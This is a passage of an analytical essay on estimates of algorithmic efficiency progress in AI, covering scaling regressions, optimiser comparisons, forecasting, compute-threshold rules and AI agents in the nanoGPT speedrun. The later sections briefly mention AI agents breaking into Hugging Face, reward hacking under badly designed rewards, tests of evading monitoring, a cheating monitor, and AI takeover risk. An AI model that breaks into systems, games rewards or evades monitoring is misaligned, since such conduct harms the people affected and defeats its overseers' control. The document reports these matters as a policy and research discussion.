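Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $Y$ is the year, $C$ the compute and $D$ the number of images. The fit gave $\alpha_{\text{year}}=0.159$ and $\alpha_{\text{comp}}=0.154$. One year of better methods therefore raises accuracy as much as multiplying compute by

$$e^{0.159/0.154}\approx 2.8.$$

When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, effective compute doubled every nine months on average, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from about 4 to 25 months. The year had no clear effect on the data term, so newer methods mainly made better use of compute.

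Their interval is wide partly because quite different parameter values fit the data almost equally well. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, and they warn that the data are too poor to test that assumption.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, applied the same idea to language models from 2012 to 2023. It treats newer models as if they had more parameters $N$ and more training data $D$ than they really had:

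$$L = E+\frac{A}{\big(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\big)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\big(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}\big)^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, $E$ is the part of it that no model can remove, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ set how fast methods improve. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The 22,000-fold total comes from applying that rate over nine and a half years.

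The Transformer alone was equivalent to almost two years of algorithmic progress in this analysis, according to MIT CSAIL, where some of the researchers worked. The study measured how well models predict text, not abilities such as coding or solving mathematical problems.

Compute and methods improved together over this period, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this criticism potentially devastating for his own estimate.

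### Many benchmarks on one scale

Newer models soon reach nearly full marks on most benchmarks, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. The model for a score is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(s_b(a_m-d_b)\big),$$

where $a_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $d_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$ and $s_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models link their tests.

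The researchers then related capability to training compute $C_m$:

$$a_m = k\ln C_m + q_m.$$

The number $q_m$ stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To avoid confusing the effects of compute and method, they estimated $k$ within families of models trained by the same recipe, where only the compute differs. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

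$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6.$$

Separating method from compute in this way depends heavily on $k$, and only three model families had enough data to estimate it: Meta's first LLaMA models, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The first two give estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, but LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20. Together, the three give a plausible range of 1 to 50 times a year. The team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Following the models with the best methods, instead of those with the highest capability, raises the central estimate to nine times a year.

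All these models of progress also assume that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale. The Rosetta Stone team call this their most important limitation and say they lacked the data to test the assumption.

### Rerunning old methods

To compare old and new methods experimentally, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it took to train the model to the same loss.

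| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GELU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05 |
| AdamW | SGD with momentum | 1.67 |

They found almost no difference between Adam and AdamW in this setting.

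They also trained an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the Transformer. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from LSTM to early Transformer, would have predicted a factor of 21.7. This may be partly because a modern network is suited to its components, so putting one old part into it does more harm than that part did in its original network.

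Four changes made since the first Transformers (to the activation function, word-order encoding, normalisation and schedule) together gained only 1.33 times, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Curves fitted across many model sizes give 1.33 for these four changes and 7.9 for the whole set, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. The gains clearly fail to multiply for the whole set, but much of the shortfall for the four later changes depends on the method of measurement.

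Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for changes they could not easily test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, about 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for tokenisers. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76, and the regression's estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

### Gains that grow with compute

To find the missing factor, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters. They subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the lowest remaining loss $\ell$ that each architecture reached with compute $C$:

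$$\ell_{\text{LSTM}}=39.7\,C^{-0.067},\qquad \ell_{\text{Transformer}}=86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage grows too. Solving each formula for $C$ shows that the compute the LSTM needs rises as the 14.9th power of $1/\ell$ and the compute the Transformer needs as the 10.8th, so the ratio between them rises as roughly the 4.2nd power. Lowering $\ell$ from 3.4 to 2.5 should therefore multiply the Transformer's advantage by about 3.6. This agrees well with the rise from 7.9 to 29 that Gundlach and colleagues found between these thresholds. They extrapolate an advantage of about 77 at the amounts of compute typical of 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

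They found no such growth for the choice of optimiser. Transformers trained with SGD improved with compute at nearly the same rate as those trained with AdamW, so AdamW's gain should stay close to 1.67. The evidence comes from small models, and SGD was less stable and almost impossible to use with batches above 128. The comparison also covers only these two optimisers, so it does not show whether Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks in larger models.

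The modern and early Transformers also improved at similar rates, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible, but if it were real and persisted, it would nearly double the modern version's advantage between $10^{16}$ operations and the scale of large models in 2023.

The other change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers balance model size against data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. At $10^{22}$ operations, their rule gives roughly one token of text per parameter, while the later Chinchilla rule recommends about 20. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older rule wastes by taking the Chinchilla loss formula as correct, without running experiments. The two rules perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested,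 but the older rule does worse in larger runs. The calculation assumes that developers followed the first rule and then the second, which is unclear for many models.

The table below shows the gains extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, the compute level used for 2023. The last column uses logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
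| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. The regression's estimate of 22,000 is now only 6.5 times that total. The difference could come from better data, tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in the fitted curves. A developer limited to $10^{16}$ operations would have gained only about 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a decade of Moore's law.

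These results change how a yearly rate of progress should be interpreted. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and as long as that continues, the measured gain over an LSTM keeps rising even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a mixture-of-experts Transformer gains 63% a year compared with an LSTM but nothing compared with an ordinary Transformer, over which its advantage stays at a factor of 2. In a regression that starts from the models of 2012, the 63% annual gain would look like a steady stream of new algorithms.

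### A long extrapolation

The total of 3,360 depends on extending curves from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and curves that fit those experiments almost perfectly can apparently give very different totals. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, but the curves still match the results at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper extrapolated to $10^{23}$ operations and found a gain of more than 20,000.

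The LSTM baseline raises the problem of tuning again. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate at each size and checked that two layers did worse than one. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters could narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

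Coming close to 22,000 is also weak confirmation, since that number could itself be wrong by a large factor. The finding that a few changes account for most of the gain is better supported. The two scale-dependent changes did so in every one of the team's sensitivity tests, though all the tests use the same small experiments.

Their share may be larger. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ operations, and the other estimates a factor of 20 at only $10^{20}$.

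### How much of the progress is better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data. Models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss, because some text is easier to predict. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data matters far more than most changes to algorithms. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and tentatively lists Muon among the minor improvements.

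In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. To avoid comparing losses on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy question-answering tasks.

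At $10^{19}$ operations, the gain was 12.0 from the newest data and 3.7 from the newest recipe. The recipe's gain combines changes to the optimiser, schedule, normalisation, activation function, positional encoding and initialisation, so the optimiser's contribution must be smaller than that unless the other changes did harm.

Changing both data and recipe gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times, overstating the total, as it would have in the MIT experiments. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply when converted into compute.

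Patel and Han's yearly rate is well below the regression's 2.8. They suggest several reasons, including that their models were too small to benefit from changes that help at scale. Many innovations also do little for efficiency in a small model but keep a large one from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, so their error bars understate the uncertainty in the gain from better recipes.

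Data quality may also matter less at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, and poor text takes up some of it. A large model can learn from much more text, so strict filtering may leave too little to train on without repeating it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large ones. The result at $10^{19}$ operations is good evidence that any account of algorithmic progress should include data quality, but the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold for frontier models.

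### Why optimiser speedups look so small in comparison

The table converts the estimates to a common yearly rate and lists what could change besides the optimiser and its tuning. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are confidence intervals and others show only the effect of changing one assumption.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Other sources of gain it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
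| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | – | Architecture, model size |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5 | 1.4–10 | Architecture, model size |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 | Architecture, data quality, balance of data and parameters |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1–50 | The same, and part of post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.7–2.6 | Architecture, balance of data and parameters |
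| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | Architecture, data quality |
| MIRI | – | 16–60 | Everything, including post-training |

An optimiser comparison such as AlgoPerf holds nearly all of these other sources fixed. It also measures a single replacement, while the yearly rates compound. The winner of AlgoPerf's first competition cut training time by 28%, a speedup of about 1.4. If progress is 2.8-fold a year, that equals about four months of progress, and a speedup of 1.1 equals about five weeks. Replacing SGD with AdamW, the largest optimiser gain in the MIT experiments, would account for about 5% of a 22,000-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale.

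The field-wide estimates also count better tuning as progress. Published models rarely use the best settings available when they were trained, so when settings later improve, part of the gain shows up in a regression as progress over time. An optimiser comparison with a well-tuned baseline is designed to exclude this gain. For the GPT-3 recipe, better tuning gave a larger gain than any new optimiser gave over a tuned AdamW.

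Post-training widens the gap further. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. These models also cost much more to run. No estimate covers post-training fully, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

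Ho's best guess is that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He says this seems too high to come from algorithms alone. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their architectures are not very different. He suspects that better data and scale-dependent changes both contribute, but is not sure that they account for the whole gain.

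*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Training compute and prices can fall at different rates, so the agreement supports any one figure less strongly than three measurements of the same quantity would.

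## What the estimates imply for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters use the yearly rate of efficiency growth to estimate how much effective compute developers will have in future. Because effective compute is a product, the growth factors multiply:

$$G_{\text{effective}} = G_{\text{physical}}\times G_{\text{efficiency}}.$$

Physical compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold a year for efficiency. At these rates, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year. The forecaster then has to convert effective compute into capability, for instance by assuming that every tenfold increase raises capability by the same amount.

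### An optimiser's speedup in weeks

If efficiency grows by a factor $G$ each year, a one-off speedup of $S$ equals

$$t=\frac{\ln S}{\ln G}$$

years of progress. At sixfold a year, a speedup of 1.4 is worth 0.19 years, or about ten weeks, and a speedup of 1.1 is worth about three weeks. The answer depends heavily on which estimate of $G$ the forecaster picks.

| Efficiency growth per year | Estimate | Speedup of 1.4 | Speedup of 1.1 |
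|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han | 39 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 2.8 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 17 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 60 | MIRI, upper end | 4 weeks | 1 week |

The whole field needs ten weeks, on average, to gain a speedup of 1.4 from better methods. That speedup would bring a forecast capability forward by less than ten weeks, because physical compute is growing too. Dividing by $\ln 24.6$ instead of $\ln 6$ to include that growth gives five and a half weeks for a speedup of 1.4 and about a week and a half for 1.1. Either speedup moves the forecast once and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

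Even that shift may be too large. The sixfold rate already includes the optimisers people adopted during the period it covers, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds the next optimiser's speedup counts the same kind of progress twice. The speedup may also apply to only part of training. If pretraining takes half of a model's training compute and the new optimiser doesn't speed up the other half, a 1.4x speedup in pretraining is only a 1.17x speedup overall.

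The yearly rate is also unlikely to be constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that a later investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

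Putting that doubling into the formula mostly suggests that compute multiples are a poor unit for the gains of the last two years, many of which came after pretraining. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute, from about 25 to about 600. With physical compute still growing 4.1-fold, efficiency would have to improve almost 150-fold a year, a figure I would not treat as a measurement.

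### Why a lower loss is not a capability forecast

Two companies have recently published data on this last step. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a held-out part of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He stresses that nobody could have said beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would therefore let us predict a future model's loss but not what the model could do.

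Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

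| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have practically the same loss but differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and comes third. Most of the evidence on optimisers in earlier sections is about pretraining loss, which explains little of the differences in this table.

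### What happens if compute growth slows

The simple forecast treats growth in physical compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency as independent. It implies that if a shortage of chips or electricity stopped physical compute from growing, efficiency would still improve sixfold a year, and effective compute would grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They attribute 88% of the gain they reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If future progress comes from similar changes, it will slow when compute growth slows.

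A small calculation gives an idea of how much is at stake. Let $s$ be the share of efficiency growth that depends on scale, and suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year while physical compute grows 4.1-fold. If the dependence follows a power law and physical compute grows by a factor $g$ instead, efficiency grows each year by

$$G_{\text{efficiency}}(g)=6^{\,1-s}\times g^{\,s\ln 6/\ln 4.1}.$$

The table shows how long effective compute takes to rise a thousandfold.

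| Growth of physical compute | $s=0$ | $s=50\%$ | $s=88\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold a year | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 2-fold a year | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | 4.1 years |
| None | 3.9 years | 7.7 years | 32 years |

The two views give identical forecasts as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, so we cannot use the historical trend to determine which is right. A modest slowdown in compute growth would add months to the forecast on one view and about two years on the other, and a complete stop would make the two forecasts differ by decades.

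The last column is not a prediction. The 88% describes 2012 to 2023, and the next decade's innovations may not have the same mix. The sixfold rate also comes from another study, which covers a later period and partly different sources of progress.

Gundlach and colleagues name two forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains at any level of compute: *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, and GATE, an economic model of AI automation. Their objection applies even without a slowdown, because the measured rate depends on the baseline, so a long historical trend does not guarantee any improvement over current models. They also expect uneven progress, with long stretches of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. If so, a yearly average is a poor predictor of progress in any particular year.

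Compute can also matter as an input to research. Developers need it to test ideas, and a method that helps only at large scale is hard to recognise in a small experiment. A forecast can therefore depend on research compute even if it assumes that every discovery helps equally at all scales.

Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies limit the share of their compute used to improve capabilities. In their example, that share is 64% of a company's compute, so a 15% cap would remove about three quarters of its capabilities research compute. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something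 more durable.

### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

The disagreement matters most for what Tom Davidson and others call a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms and the better algorithms make AI systems better at research, with no additional hardware. If algorithmic gains require ever larger training runs, this loop should stall.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the direction of this argument but guesses that the effect is small. He thinks the effect depends on how people measure progress, and that AI companies probably measure theirs every few months.

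His own invented example helps explain why the interval matters. In it, a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If the advantage follows a power law in between, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, then in three months compute grows by 42% and the advantage by about 4%. Over ten years at that rate, the advantage would grow almost fivefold. In a comparison with a decade-old baseline, all of that increase appears as algorithmic progress. A company that compares each quarter's methods with the previous quarter's counts the mixture-of-experts design only once, when it adopts it, because the design is part of the baseline from then on.

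This seems right about inflated measurements, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that the supply of good ideas depends on growing compute. Some methods are useless below a certain scale, and a company whose compute had stopped growing would never reach that scale. Quarterly measurements taken while compute was growing would include gains from such methods, which the company could not count on after the growth stopped. Davidson acknowledges that he is guessing when he calls the effect "small", and he asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle its size.

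### Frontier models trained with less than expected

Kaplan wrote in his December post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

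If outsiders overestimate a model's training compute, they underestimate its efficiency by the same factor. A constant error would not change the estimated growth rate of efficiency, but a growing error would lower it. Suppose outsiders believe that a company's training compute grows 4.1-fold a year when it only doubles. The company's effective compute must still grow 25-fold a year to explain its models' capabilities, so efficiency must be growing about 12-fold a year, not sixfold. Nobody outside Anthropic can make this correction yet, because an upper limit of $10^{26}$ does not show how compute changed from one model to the next.

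The statement also counts against the strictest version of the scale-dependent view. If capabilities rose this much while training runs stayed below $10^{26}$ operations, ever larger runs cannot have been the main cause. But this does not show that progress is independent of compute. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can train a fairly small model after using far more compute on the experiments that made it good. His account fits a forecast based on research compute better than one based on the size of the largest run. However, it comes from a company describing its own methods, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the account may not apply to other developers.

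In explaining OpenAI's own progress, Pachocki also does not separate the contribution of research from that of compute. He attributes the steep fall in the company's pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation.

### Rules that count operations

Some AI rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The appeal is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when nobody can test the model yet. But efficiency gains erode any fixed threshold. At sixfold a year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations now takes a tenth as many after

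$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6}\approx 1.3$$

years. Lowering a threshold tenfold therefore buys about 15 months at that rate, or a little over two years at 2.8-fold.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew much the same conclusion on the day of Kaplan's post. He said that a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations could miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident (a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026) outside the rules. Anthropic had called $10^{26}$ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. Since June 2026 it has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation seem somewhat less self-serving.

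He also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. Kaplan makes a similar case about limits on pretraining loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, and it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the intended task. He would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks run after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company.

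A low compute threshold can still be useful as a first filter for deciding which developers must test and report. It would catch some harmless models, and the burden on their developers would depend on what the rule then requires. The threshold becomes a worse measure of danger every year, but nobody can say how quickly because the yearly rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

### AI agents in the optimiser speedrun

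All of these forecasts would change if AI systems began to find better training methods themselves. The nanoGPT speedrun has become a popular test of this because it has an exact score and a public history of human attempts. In an early version, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, agents only had to reproduce 19 past records. They started from the previous record's program and sometimes received hints as detailed as a paper's description of the method.

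Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, was a more demanding test. It tested 18 AI models on the contest's optimiser track in 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access and no human help. It started from a tuned version of Muon that trains a 124-million-parameter model to the target loss in 3,290 steps. The best human attempt at the time needed 2,600.

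Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. It saved 564 steps, or 81.7% of the 690 that the best human attempt saved.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed | Steps after 24 hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | 3,205 | 1.1 |
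| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 1.1 |

A result measured as a percentage of a gap depends on where the gap ends. Fable 5's result would have easily beaten the best human entry in May, which took 2,990 steps. In an experiment Prime Intellect ran that month, two agents did about 10,000 training runs and reached 2,930 steps. Prime Intellect suspects that they relied too much on ideas others had already posted, so it cut off internet access in August.

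To claim a result, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times with fixed random seeds, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that chance would produce only about once in a thousand attempts. An AI monitor audited the runs every hour, and the team stopped using it after it found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

The ranking is less certain than the individual results. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about a day, so the table shows selected runs. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Much of Fable 5's final lead came later, in a run three times as long as Opus 5's. Prime Intellect reports, however, that these two models led under equal budgets of time, experiments or output.

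What distinguished the better agents was mostly careful experimenting. They repeated borderline tests on several seeds, went back to ideas that had failed under an older recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker ones dropped an idea after one bad run or blamed it for their own bugs. Kimi K3 worked out new coefficients for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration that brought the singular values to within 0.1% of one, where the usual ones left them between 0.68 and 1.13. The loss was 0.002 higher in training, so it gave up the idea. (By the contest's own margin, chance alone could produce a difference that small between two single runs.)

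None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning recipes combined known techniques, such as limiting the size of weights and updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the models lack originality or the contest rewards refining existing methods.

Agents have done less well in similar tests. Prime Intellect cites Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents with about 2.7 days on one machine recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. METR (2026) estimates from the contest's history that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly \$2,500 in human labour. It proposes measuring an agent by its "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which humans become the cheaper way to improve the program. Prime Intellect reports that METR gave its own agents up to \$10,000 each, including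 GPU time. At the human rate, that sum would pay for the labour behind an improvement of about 4%.

### Would these speedups pass AlgoPerf's tests?

Going from 3,290 steps to 2,726 is a speedup of 1.21, about the same as careful estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW in large models. But AlgoPerf would test the recipe in several ways that the contest does not.

Time is the simplest to check. The optimiser track counts steps, so Fable 5's recipe loses its whole advantage if each step takes 21% longer. Some of its likely ingredients, such as averaging weights, add very little time per step, while more elaborate versions of Muon can add a lot. An afternoon would be enough to time the finished recipe and the baseline on the same machine and see whether the recipe is still faster.

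The agents spent days adjusting one recipe to one small network, one dataset and one target. Self-tuning would be a harder test, because the same settings would have to work on all nine workloads, a requirement that already cut Muon's average speed by about half. I expect most of the 1.21 speedup would disappear. External tuning would be less demanding, since an entrant could submit five settings. A fair trial would also give the baseline a comparable amount of new tuning, because some of the agents' gains may come from better settings for Muon rather than a better method. Starting from a tuned entry limits this problem but does not remove it, because the agents then ran hundreds of further experiments.

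The methods may also not work at larger scale. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from such a contest carry over to real training. The argument from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the search is biased, since agents that test ideas on a network of 124 million parameters will discard any method that helps only in larger ones. The best counterexample is Muon, which came from the same contest and was later used to train some of the largest models. In an April post, METR (2026) counted four recent records on the main speedrun that AI agents had contributed. One success like Muon among many small improvements is enough to make the search worthwhile, but not to assume that a typical improvement carries over to larger models.

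Speedruns also give unusually fast feedback, since an agent learns within minutes or hours whether an idea worked. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test without such fast feedback. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work.

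Inside the AI companies, agents already do a lot of research work that needs no new ideas. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involve launching one. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's investigators attribute most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing AI research. Pachocki thinks a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, by analogy with what happened in mathematics.

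A forecaster who takes this seriously should let the yearly rate rise over time instead of adding the agents' speedups to a fixed rate. The speedrun results are weak evidence about how fast it will rise. They show that agents can now reproduce most of the gain from a human improvement when the result can be scored exactly and experiments take little compute. The forecaster would also need to know how much of the remaining work in AI research is like that, which no benchmark measures yet.
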